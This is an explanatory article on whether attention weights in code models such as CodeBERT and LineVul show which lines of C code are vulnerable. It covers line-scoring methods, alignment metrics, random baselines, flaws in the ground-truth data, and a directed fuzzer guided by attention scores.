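# Do attention weights in code models show which code matters? The effects of names and long lines

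## What is an attention weight, and how does it become a score for a line of code?

An attention weight is a number inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of small units and repeatedly updates its representation of each unit with a mixture of information from the others. Each weight sets one unit's share of that mixture, so a weight of 0.40 from unit A to unit B means that B supplies 40% of the mixture used to update A. The model computes new weights for every input, and anyone with access to its internals can print them.

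This has made attention weights a popular kind of explanation. A model may label a C function as vulnerable to attack without identifying the line at fault, which a programmer needs to know. Several tools therefore add up the attention weights on each line and present the lines with the highest totals as the probable location of the defect. Whether the totals should be used this way is in dispute. Most of the evidence comes from one fairly narrow field, detecting security vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, and from small models such as CodeBERT, a 2020 transformer trained on source code.

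### Tokens

A transformer reads code as tokens. CodeBERT gets its tokens from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text into a new symbol. Common strings become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several. Identifiers (the names of variables, functions and types) are often rare because programmers make them up. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) gives the example of a function called `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which becomes eight tokens: `un`, `Prem`, `ul`, `Sk`, `Image`, `To`, `Prem` and `ul`.

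Splitting identifiers into pieces helps the model a good deal. When Fu and Tantithamthavorn replaced the pieces with whole words, their detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.91 to 0.42, probably because a vocabulary of whole words has no useful entry for a rare name. But a split identifier has a separate attention score for each piece, so whoever builds a tool must decide how to combine them.

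### From queries and keys to weights

The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in CodeBERT) that encodes the token and its position in the input. Three matrices learned in training turn this vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the operation as a kind of lookup. The network compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens, and the more closely a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result.

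In detail, take the query of token i and the key of token j, multiply them number by number and add up the products. Divide this dot product by √d, where d is the length of the key. Then apply the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares of one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The sum in the denominator runs over every token m in the input. The attention weight from token i to token j is aᵢⱼ, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values into matrices and write the operation for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Dividing by √d helps training. If the components of queries and keys are independent with variance one, their dot product has variance d, and very large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

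The formula limits what a weight can mean. The denominator makes the weights of token i add up to one, even if nothing else in the function is relevant to that token. The weight is also only one factor in the product aᵢⱼvⱼ, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds less to the output than a modest weight on a long vector.

### Attention given and attention received

The weights for one input form a square table, the attention matrix, with a row for each token that gives attention and a column for each token that receives it. For example, an input might consist of the four tokens `free`, `(`, `buf` and `)`. If one token's scaled dot products with the four keys are 0.69, 0, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 2, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 5, gives weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. To keep the sums simple, all four tokens in this example have the same row.

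| Attention from | to `free` | to `(` | to `buf` | to `)` | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `free` | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| `(` | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| `buf` | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| `)` | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **Attention received** | **1.60** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **4.00** |

The softmax makes every row sum to one, but the column sums can differ. Here, `free` receives 1.6 and each of the other tokens receives 0.8. Tools use this column sum, or attention received, as a token's score. The column sums always add up to the number of tokens, so the average score within one matrix is exactly one, and a token can score above average only if others score below it. The score therefore ranks tokens against others in the same input, and does not measure danger on a scale that can be compared between functions.

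Row sums, by contrast, are useless as scores because every row adds up to 1, but it is easy to write one down by mistake. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) defines the entry in row i and column j as the attention that token i puts on token j. Its printed formula for the relevance of token i then sums row i over every attention matrix in a layer. With twelve matrices, every token in every function would score exactly 12. The paper's results differ between the first and last layers of the same model, which could not happen with a constant score, so the mistake is presumably only in the notation.

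Column sums also depend on which tokens each token can attend to. CodeBERT is an encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. Most models that generate text are decoders, which set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the four tokens above spread their attention evenly in a decoder, the first would receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last would receive 0.25. Early tokens receive more attention simply because more tokens can attend to them. Column sums from a decoder, unlike those from CodeBERT, need a correction for this before they can count as evidence about the code.

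### Heads and layers

A transformer computes many attention matrices for each input. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads because a single head averages everything into one mixture, whereas several can pick up different relations between the tokens at once. The layer joins the heads' outputs, adds the result to its input vectors, and passes each position through a small feed-forward network. The resulting vectors are the input to the next layer. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every function it processes.

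In the first layer, the vector at position j encodes only token j and its position. In every later layer, it also contains information from other tokens, so a weight on position j is a weight on that mixture. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023), a study of vulnerability detectors, says that a high score from token i to token j makes the model focus more on the previous layer's encoding of token j. A heat map that colours the word at position j does not show this mixing.

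When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they suggested that attention might also make models easier to interpret. They observed that many heads in their translation models seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. They supported this with examples in an appendix but did not measure it.

### Which models expose their attention weights

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can compute its attention weights, usually with Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the library can return one array for each layer, containing the weights after the softmax. Each array has four dimensions: the input's position in the batch, the head, the token that gives attention and the token that receives it.

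Even with an open model, the weights may take some effort to get. An attention matrix grows with the square of the input's length. For 512 tokens it has 262,144 entries, or about 38 million across CodeBERT's 144 heads, which is manageable, but for 100,000 tokens a single head has ten billion. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic implementation builds the full matrix in memory, while the faster ones rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. The library doesn't require attention functions to return weights, so a user who asks for them while a fast implementation is running can get an empty result for every layer. The user must then switch to the basic implementation, which the library allows without reloading the model.

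A company that sells access to a closed model through an API, an interface that accepts text and sends text back, generally does not share the attention weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives this as a reason to develop methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs. *OmniTrace* (2026), a method for tracing generated statements back to their sources, does rely on attention weights and lists API-only models as outside its scope. Outside researchers cannot inspect a closed model's attention, which is partly why research on attention in code has stayed with small open models.

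### How LineVul scores a line

LineVul, the detector that Fu and Tantithamthavorn published in 2022, is the standard example of a tool that turns attention into line scores. They trained and tested it on BigVul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions from 348 open-source GitHub projects. The functions date from 2002 to 2019 and cover 91 types of weakness. BigVul labels 10,900 of the functions as vulnerable. It also marks 44,603 of roughly five million lines as vulnerable, or 0.88%. Within a vulnerable function, the median share of marked lines is 7%. According to the *LineVul Replication Package*, the experiments use three columns of the dataset: the function's text, a label for the function as a whole, and a version of the function that marks the lines the fix added or deleted.

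Fu and Tantithamthavorn first trained LineVul to classify functions as vulnerable or not. They added a single linear layer to the pretrained CodeBERT and trained the whole model on 80% of the functions, keeping 10% for choosing the best version and 10% for testing. LineVul was not trained on the marks on individual lines, so any information its attention gives about defective lines is a by-product of learning to classify functions.

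Once the model has labelled a function as vulnerable, the scoring code sums each column of each head's attention matrix, which gives the attention that each token received. It then adds these sums over the 12 heads, so that every token has one score, with an average of 12. Next it sets to zero the scores of the two special tokens that the tokeniser places at the start and end of every input, since they belong to no line. Finally it adds up the token scores on each line, using newlines to separate the lines, and ranks the lines from the highest total to the lowest. Because a line's score is a sum and not an average, it depends on how many tokens the line has. In the published test, this ranking put at least one marked line among the top ten in 65% of the vulnerable functions that the model had recognised.

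CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and two of them are the markers, so any code after the first 510 tokens is cut off. Pintore and colleagues, who used the same limit and the same test data, found that 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions were longer than that. In those functions, a defect after the cutoff gets no score.

The LineVul paper and the code differ on which layers supply the attention scores. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they combine the self-attention scores from all 12 encoder blocks. Pintore and colleagues state that LineVul uses the attention of the first layer, and they chose to examine that layer for this reason. Code that builds on the LineVul release and imports its scoring functions is consistent with their account. It selects `attentions[0][0]`, the first layer's attention for the first input, and then loops over the 12 heads, storing each head's matrix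 in a variable named `layer_attention`. CodeBERT has 12 layers and 12 heads, so the loop takes 12 steps under either reading, which may explain the description in the paper.

First-layer weights depend on which tokens are present and where they are, before any information about the surrounding program has reached them. Eleven more layers lie between these weights and the classifier's prediction. The classifier reads only the final vector at the start marker, but the line score counts the attention that every token gives, most of which goes into vectors that the classifier never reads directly.

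### Three meanings of "important"

Fu and Tantithamthavorn justify the ranking with the intuition that the tokens contributing most to the prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. They assume both that the attention a token receives measures its contribution to the prediction and that contributing to the prediction marks a defect. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true. Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "important", which can mean that a piece of code changed the model's output, that it matters to what the program does, or that it contains the defect.

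To find out whether a line changed the output, a researcher has to delete or replace the line, run the model again, and measure how much the predicted probability changes. An explanation is faithful if it reports such effects correctly, even if the model relied on something irrelevant. For example, if a model flags a function because of a variable's name, a faithful explanation points to the name. The marked lines in BigVul can't show whether a line changed the output, because they contain no information about the model.

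Whether a line matters to what a program does depends on the program and can be determined without running the model. Compilers and program analysers can work out which statements affect a given value or control whether another statement executes. These results can then be compared with attention. For each attention head, the 2023 study of vulnerability detectors picked out the tokens with the highest attention scores and calculated how much they overlapped with the tokens that make up the meaning of a bug. A good overlap would suggest that the model had learned something about how bugs work, but it would not show whether the model used that knowledge to reach its verdict.

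Comparing the scores with ground-truth lines, the lines that a dataset marks as defective, tests whether they locate the defect itself. LineVul's ranking was tested this way, and this is the test that matters to a programmer with a bug to fix. But it is only as reliable as the marks. A mark that comes from a fix records where somebody edited the function, and people sometimes repair a fault at some distance from its cause.

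The function `path_name`, which Pintore and colleagues examined, shows that a line of code can matter in one sense but not another. Its defect is on line 14, where `strcpy` copies a string of any length into a block of memory that may be too short for it. A CodeBERT detector correctly labelled the function as vulnerable, but its first-layer attention was highest on other lines, including line 18, which copies memory with `memcpy`. Line 18 matters to what the program does, but it is not the marked defect. The attention scores can't show whether line 18 changed the model's output. Testing that would require removing the `memcpy` call and running the detector again.

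Pintore and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. In Devign, the detector's training dataset, `memcpy` occurs in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. These counts plausibly explain why the model might overlook `strcpy`. They are weaker evidence that `memcpy` itself triggers the vulnerable label, because `memcpy` is common in all kinds of C code, and Pintore and colleagues don't report how many of the functions Devign labels as safe contain it.

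## How often do high attention scores fall on defective lines?

A ranking that fails on the function `path_name` could still work on most functions, so researchers have compared attention scores with ground-truth lines over whole test sets. The transformer results below all come from small models (CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small) tested on C and C++ functions.

### LineVul's result in 2022

Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested LineVul's ranking with four measures. The 65% given earlier is its top-10 accuracy, the share of vulnerable functions in which at least one marked line is among the ten highest-scoring lines. The initial false alarm count is the number of unmarked lines a reader inspects, starting from the top of the ranking, before reaching a marked one. Both measures cover only the vulnerable functions that the model labelled correctly.

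Fu and Tantithamthavorn compared attention with five attribution methods, which use gradients or a similar calculation to estimate how strongly a model's output depends on each input token. These were saliency, DeepLift, DeepLiftSHAP, GradientSHAP and layer integrated gradients. Attention had a top-10 accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for the other methods, and a median of 1 initial false alarm, compared with 3 to 4. All six methods used the same trained model, so the differences come from the scoring alone. Fu and Tantithamthavorn concluded that attention was the better tool and recommended it for future research.

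The other two measures put all 504,886 lines of the test set in one list, starting with the functions that LineVul rates most likely to be vulnerable. Effort@20%Recall is the share of the list that a reader must inspect to find 20% of the marked lines. It was 0.75% (3,786 lines) with attention and 1.06% to 1.60% with the five other methods. A reader who picked lines at random would have to inspect 20% of them. Recall@1%LOC is the share of marked lines that appear in the first 1% of the list. It was 24% with attention and 13% to 19% with the other methods. Much of the improvement over random picking comes from knowing which functions to read, since 97% of the functions that LineVul labelled as vulnerable were.

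### What would a random ranking achieve?

Fu and Tantithamthavorn don't report how a random ranking would score, and for top-10 accuracy this matters a great deal. If a function has n lines, v of them marked, the chance that a random ranking puts at least one marked line in the top k is

P = 1 − C(n − v, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k lines out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen lines are unmarked. For 30 lines with 2 marked and k = 10, it equals (20 × 19) / (30 × 29), or 0.44, so a random ranking succeeds 56% of the time.

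The table gives results for three functions invented for illustration. The results are not estimates for BigVul, but the functions' proportions are realistic. In BigVul's vulnerable functions, the median share of marked lines is 7%, and the average function has about four marked lines.

| Lines | Marked lines | Hit in top 2 | Hit in top 5 | Hit in top 10 | Median false alarms | Mean false alarms |
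|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 13% | 31% | 56% | 8 | 9.3 |
| 60 | 4 | 13% | 30% | 53% | 9 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 7 | 14% | 31% | 53% | 9 | 11.6 |

Short functions raise the chance level further. According to Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 1,840 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions have fewer than ten lines, so any ranking of their lines puts a marked line in the top ten. If all the other functions resembled those in the table, a random ranking would have a top-10 accuracy of 61% to 64%. Long functions with few marked lines lower the chance level. For a function with 5 marked lines out of 200, it is only 23%. The true level depends on the length and number of marked lines of every function in the test. Until somebody calculates it, an accuracy of 0.65 is weak evidence that attention finds defects, and the five other methods may have done no better than chance.

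The false alarms are better evidence. A median of 1 false alarm means that in at least half of the functions, one of the top two lines was marked. In the table, a random ranking puts a marked line in the top two only 13% or 14% of the time, and its median is 8 or 9 false alarms. LineVul's attention scores therefore contained information about where the marked lines were. That information may not have been about defects, because ranking lines by their number of tokens might also beat chance.

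LineVul placed a marked line among its two highest-scoring lines in half of the functions, but among its top ten in only 65%. One likely reason for this surprisingly small increase is CodeBERT's 512-token limit. In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025), Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski found that 69% of the marked lines in BigVul lie beyond that limit, so they get no score.

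A later test was less favourable. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) used LineVul as a baseline for a new detector and reports that LineVul had a top-5 accuracy of 0.39 and 11.6 initial false alarms. The 11.6 is presumably a mean, which a few very long functions can raise without affecting the median. Compared with the table, the accuracy is somewhat better than chance, but the number of false alarms is not. This comparison, too, depends on the length of the tested functions.

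### Detection Alignment

Top-10 accuracy and false alarms depend only on the order of the lines. Detection Alignment, which Pintore and colleagues introduced in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, also takes the size of the scores into account. They first rescale the line scores within each function to run from 0 to 1. Each marked line then has a target value of 1 and every other line a target of 0. For each line, they take the smaller and the larger of the score and the target, and divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones:

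DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the score of line l and gₗ is its target. The formula is a fuzzy version of the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap of two sets by dividing the size of their intersection by the size of their union. Because every target is 0 or 1, the numerator is the total score of the marked lines, and the denominator is the number of marked lines plus the total score of the unmarked lines.

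In `path_name`, for example, the only marked line has a score of 0.354, about a third of the maximum. The other lines' scores add up to 7.392. Detection Alignment is therefore 0.354 / (1 + 7.392), or 0.042.

Pintore and colleagues trained three models (CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small) on each of three datasets (BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul). PrimeVul is a newer dataset that merges several older ones, including BigVul, and corrects for duplicates and wrong labels. They tested all nine detectors on BigVul's test set, because its defective lines are marked, and scored the lines in four ways. Two methods used attention, one from the first layer and one from the last. The third, integrated gradients, changes a neutral input into the real one in small steps and adds up each token's effect on the output. The fourth, AttnLRP, passes shares of the output back through the network, layer by layer,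 to the tokens.

| Training data | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5-Small | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
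| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5-Small | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | LineVul | below 0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5-Small | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

LineVul trained on BigVul recognises vulnerable functions with an F1 score of 0.91, but its alignment with the vulnerable lines is only 0.12 using first-layer attention and 0.10 using last-layer attention. No combination of model, data and method scores above 0.14. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most correct predictions are based on lines without a vulnerability.

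These numbers also need a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose a score gives every line a 1, and so carries no information. Its alignment is then the share of lines that are marked, or 0.07 for the median function. The average over all functions is higher because the shares are very uneven. A quarter of BigVul's vulnerable functions have at least 20% of their lines marked, another quarter have between 7% and 20%, and another between 2.5% and 7%. Even if every function were at the bottom of its range, the average would be 0.074. The real average is probably well above that, though missed functions and truncated code would lower it. An alignment of 0.12 may therefore be little better than that of an uninformative score.

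The detectors trained on Devign provide similar evidence. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a program that labelled every function as vulnerable would have an F1 score of 0.106. The Devign detectors score between 0.10 and 0.13, so they can barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones here. Their first-layer alignment, at 0.118 to 0.134, is still about the same as that of the detectors trained on BigVul, so an alignment of 0.12 can't be the result of skill at recognising the vulnerabilities in this dataset.

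However, a detector can have low alignment and still rank lines well. If the 4 marked lines in a 60-line function score 1 and all the others score 0.5, the marked lines rank at the top, but the alignment is 4 / (4 + 28), or 0.125, almost the same as LineVul's. Attention scores tend to be spread out like this because the softmax gives every token some attention. Near misses also don't count toward alignment. In one function that Pintore and colleagues show, the defect is on line 4 and the detector's highest scores are on lines 3 and 5. The alignment is poor, but a programmer who looked at those lines would be unlikely to overlook line 4.

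The PrimeVul rows are harder to interpret. Pintore and colleagues count the alignment of a missed function as zero, so a detector that misses most vulnerable functions must have a low average. But this can't account for the whole drop. With an F1 score of 0.17, CodeBERT must have recognised at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, even if it raised no false alarms. If those functions had the usual alignment of 0.12, the average would be about 0.011, roughly 250 times the reported figure. Without another explanation for the gap, these rows are a poor basis for conclusions about attention.

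### Is attention to blame?

Integrated gradients and AttnLRP were no better than attention at finding the defective lines, and in LineVul and CodeT5-Small trained on BigVul, they did worse than first-layer attention. Both methods trace the prediction back to the input, and Pintore and colleagues consider them more reliable than raw attention scores. If they are right, the detectors rely on lines not marked as defective, and a better explanation method would only show this more accurately. The mismatch would then be at least partly the fault of the detectors or the marks.

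*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a study of older detectors, supports this and includes the random baseline that the other studies lack. It applied ten explanation methods to seven detectors. None of the detectors was a transformer and none of the methods used attention weights, so the results can't show how well attention locates defective lines. They do show whether other methods also locate them poorly.

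Cheng and colleagues measured fidelity and coverage for the detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens. Fidelity is the average drop in the predicted probability of a vulnerability when they altered the tokens that a method had ranked highest. Coverage is the share of tokens in the lines changed by the fix that were among those top-ranked tokens. For comparison, they picked tokens at random five times for each function. The table shows the results for BigVul functions and the top seven tokens. Each range covers five methods, and the last column gives what the coverage would be if all seven tokens were in the changed lines.

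| Detector | Fidelity | Fidelity, random | Coverage | Coverage, random | Best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM | 0.11–0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| SySeVR | 0.09–0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.24–0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

All the methods found tokens that affected the prediction far more than random ones did, but these tokens were hardly more likely than random ones to be in the lines that the fix changed. This is clearest for LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the detector's responses. For the VulDeePecker detector, altering the seven tokens selected with LIME lowered the predicted probability by 0.39 on average. But those tokens covered just 3% of the fix, the same share as randomly chosen tokens, so the detector relied mostly on something other than the repaired code.

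On SARD, a collection of test programs with known weaknesses, coverage was usually above the random level but far below the best possible. Cheng and colleagues also repaired some of the vulnerable SARD functions by hand. The detectors still labelled many of these hand-repaired functions as vulnerable, more often than they mislabelled the repaired versions that came with the dataset. This suggests that the detectors had learned to recognise particular repairs rather than the vulnerability itself.

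Al Debeyan and colleagues directly compared the lines that contributed to LineVul's predictions with the marked lines. They retrained LineVul on BigVul, where it reached an F1 score of 0.92 and recognised 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions. They then scored the lines of those 937 functions with layer integrated gradients, not attention. This method can give negative scores, and they counted a line as contributing if its total was above zero. The paper's results section and table show that 62% of the marked lines contributed by this standard, but its conclusion gives 57%, and its abstract states that 43% of cases rested on biases in the dataset.

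Both figures use a much looser standard than the alignment of 0.12, since a line with a tiny positive score counts as much as the highest-scoring one. If half of all lines had positive totals, a method that scored lines at random would also find half of the marked lines. Al Debeyan and colleagues don't report how many unmarked lines had positive totals, so we can't tell how far 62% is above chance. *Does data sampling improve deep learning based vulnerability detection?* gives a similar estimate for other detectors. In at least 33% of cases in its datasets, the predictions were not based on the vulnerable statements.

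Al Debeyan and colleagues checked the mismatches by hand and found that LineVul often assigned positive scores to lines with risky operations, such as memory management or input validation, that were not themselves defective, much like the `memcpy` call in `path_name`. In 39% of the recognised functions, at least one comment also had a positive score, although comments don't affect what a program does. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because a function with several comments would often have one above zero by chance.

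They then removed all comments from the dataset, added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions as examples of safe code, and trained LineVul again. Its F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of marked lines that contributed rose from 62% to 68%. This fits the idea that flaws in the training data had drawn the detector to the wrong lines. But they made several changes at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any single one.

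### Errors in the ground truth

The marked lines are a doubtful standard because a fix often contains edits unrelated to the vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found labelling errors in BigVul, which arose mainly because it is hard to trace which statements in a fix relate to the vulnerability. For the same reason, they left BigVul out of an experiment that needed pairs of functions differing only in the repair. Also, if the defect is a missing check, the fix adds a line, so the old version has no faulty line to mark.

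Al Debeyan and colleagues removed the comments from BigVul's functions, then dropped every vulnerable function that was now identical to its repaired version. This reduced the number of vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716, so in 29% of the original functions the recorded fix had changed no code. No score could locate a defect in those functions, and an attention peak that misses a changed comment is hardly a failure. Al Debeyan and colleagues also know of no dataset that marks root causes instead of changed lines.

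Some smaller collections have more carefully marked defective lines. In *ANVIL*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the Magma benchmark to develop a line-level detector. Each of Magma's 138 vulnerabilities comes with an input that triggers the bug, which ties the 256 marked lines to a demonstrable fault. For another test, they picked out the vulnerable lines by hand from the fixes for 100 recent vulnerabilities, because a fix may also change irrelevant lines. Such collections are much smaller than BigVul because they take a lot of work to make.

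Attention may not match the relevant lines even when those lines are better marked. In *Can Deep Learning Models Learn the Vulnerable Patterns for Vulnerability Detection?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2022) marked the relevant lines by hand in short synthetic Java programs. They trained four non-transformer models, each with a single attention layer whose weights determined how much each statement contributed to the classifier's input vector. Attention therefore affected the prediction much more directly than it does in LineVul. All four models had F1 scores above 95%.

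Safe programs in this dataset have one marked statement, the one that prevents the vulnerability, and a random ranking would put it in the top half 50% of the time. A graph neural network, which reads the program as a network of linked statements, put it there in 86% of cases. A recurrent network, which reads the statements one after another, did so in 41%, worse than chance, although its F1 score was slightly higher than the graph network's. In the vulnerable programs, nearly all of which have two marked statements, the four models put at least one of them in the top half in 80% to 87% of cases, compared with about 75% for a random ranking. A more telling test counts only the highest-scoring statement. Yan and colleagues report that it was a marked one in 18% to 29% of the vulnerable programs, while chance would give about 12.5%.

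## What happened when a software testing tool relied on attention scores?

Another way to judge attention scores is to test whether they improve a tool. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Distance* with a directed fuzzer, a program that searches for inputs that trigger a suspected bug. With line scores from a LineVul-style model, the fuzzer reproduced many known vulnerabilities several times faster, but it failed to reproduce some that it had found without the scores.

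### Directed fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. It keeps a pool of inputs, called seeds, and alters them at random to make new ones. A directed fuzzer also receives a target, such as a recently changed line, and makes more new inputs from the seeds that bring execution close to it. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017) introduced this approach with AFLGo, an extension of the undirected fuzzer AFL.

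*An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how AFLGo calculates distance using basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from start to end without branching. The target block has a distance of 0. If a block calls a function that can lead to the target, its distance is ten times the number of calls between that function and the target. Any other block's distance depends on how many steps it is from such a calling block. A seed's distance is the average distance of all the blocks it ran.

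Many blocks have the same distance, often a multiple of ten. For CVE-2016-9827, a publicly listed vulnerability in the program `swftophp`, Wang and colleagues found that 56% of the 290 distances were exactly 10. Ties can hide important differences. On the way to CVE-2016-4487, the program enters a function with 23 parallel branches, only some of which lead to the bug. AFLGo assigns a distance of 20 to a branch that leads to the bug and to several that don't.

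Ties between blocks may matter less than these numbers suggest, because AFLGo compares seeds by their average distances. Two seeds that run different code can have different averages even if many of their blocks are tied.

### From line scores to distances

Wang and colleagues took over LineVul's design and trained the model on BigVul, after searching the training data for code from their test programs and removing it. By their formula, a line's score is the sum of its tokens' attention over all twelve layers, and a block's score is the sum of its lines' scores. They cap the block scores at the value that marks off the top tenth, so that a few extreme blocks don't dominate, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

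w(m) = (min(s(m), c) − s_min) / (c − s_min)

Here s(m) is the score of block m, c is the cap and s_min is the lowest block score. If all scores are equal, w is 0.5. The new distance, which they call attention distance, is

new distance = old distance × (1.5 − w(m))

Suppose the lowest block score in a program is 20 and the cap is 120. The table follows three invented blocks that all start at a distance of 20.

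| Block | Line scores | Block score | After cap | w | Multiplier | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 35, 20 | 95 | 95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 28 |
| C | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 300 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 |

The two blocks are no longer tied. But block B's single line scores about the same as the average line in block A, 32, so block A comes out much closer to the target mainly because it has three lines.

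The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so attention can also reverse the order of blocks that were not tied. A block with the highest weight can rank ahead of one with the lowest weight that is up to three times closer.

Wang and colleagues describe the new distance as capturing logical relationships between pieces of code, but w(m) depends only on the block and the code around it. Every block would keep the same weight if the fuzzer were looking for a different bug in the same program. The weights can therefore favour code that gets a lot of attention from a vulnerability detector, but they can't reflect how a block relates to a particular target.

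### Results on 38 vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues ran each fuzzer 50 times on each of 38 known vulnerabilities in C programs, with a limit of 12,000 seconds per run. They changed nothing in AFLGo except the distances. They report that both versions reproduced 21 of the vulnerabilities consistently and that the attention version was faster on 19, by a factor of 3.43 on average. The largest gain was on CVE-2017-7303 in the program `strip`, where the mean time fell from 144 to 18 seconds. The distance of `find_link`, a function on the path to that bug, fell from 10 to 5. This multiplier of 0.5 means that `find_link` was in the top tenth by attention.

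The results for individual vulnerabilities are less favourable than this summary. They do include 21 speed-up factors, but 3.43 is the average of only 19, leaving out the two slowdowns (0.20 and 0.97). The average of all 21 is 3.16. Even this understates slowdowns, because a fivefold speed-up counts as 5 and a fivefold slowdown as 0.2. The geometric mean, which treats the two symmetrically, is about 2.4.

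Some entries also contradict each other:

- CVE-2017-7578 has a speed-up of 1.74 but no time for the attention version.
- For CVE-2017-16828, the mean times are 227 seconds without attention and 45 with it, a fivefold gain. The listed speed-up is 0.97, and the text counts this case as a failure.
- Both versions failed on CVE-2016-4491 in more than half of their runs, so neither reproduced it consistently. Its speed-up of 5.38 compares successful runs only.
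- AFLGo, DAFL and WindRanger (the last two are newer directed fuzzers) have exactly the same times for CVE-2017-14940 as for CVE-2017-8393, a bug in another program. This is probably a copying error.

The averages also leave out every vulnerability that only one version reproduced. Wang and colleagues also added attention to DAFL and WindRanger, and each of the three fuzzers reproduced fewer vulnerabilities with attention than without it. The counts below include every vulnerability with a reported time, even if the fuzzer found it in fewer than half of its runs.

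| Fuzzer | Reported average speed-up | Reproduced only without attention | Reproduced only with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFLGo | 3.43 | 7 | 3 |
| DAFL | 3.30 | 6 | 2 |
| WindRanger | 1.73 | 9 | 2 |

Plain AFLGo reproduced CVE-2017-11728 in a median of 185 seconds. The attention version failed in more than half of its runs, so its median was over 12,000 seconds, at least 65 times longer. In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) warn that leaving out timed-out runs can bias a comparison, because a timeout is itself informative.

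Attention still helped AFLGo more often than it hurt. Of the 30 vulnerabilities that at least one of the two versions reproduced, the attention version had a better mean time on 20 and a worse one on 8. One was a tie, and the other is the contradictory CVE-2017-16828.

### How reliable are the times?

Fifty runs for each vulnerability is a good number. Kim and colleagues recommend more than 20, after finding that the ranking of fuzzers could change from one set of 10 or 20 runs to the next. When Wen and colleagues changed only how AFLGo averages distances, AFLGo reproduced CVE-2016-4487 2.55 times faster, but with ten runs of each version the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests, though chance alone is unlikely to explain so many large gains with 50 runs per vulnerability.

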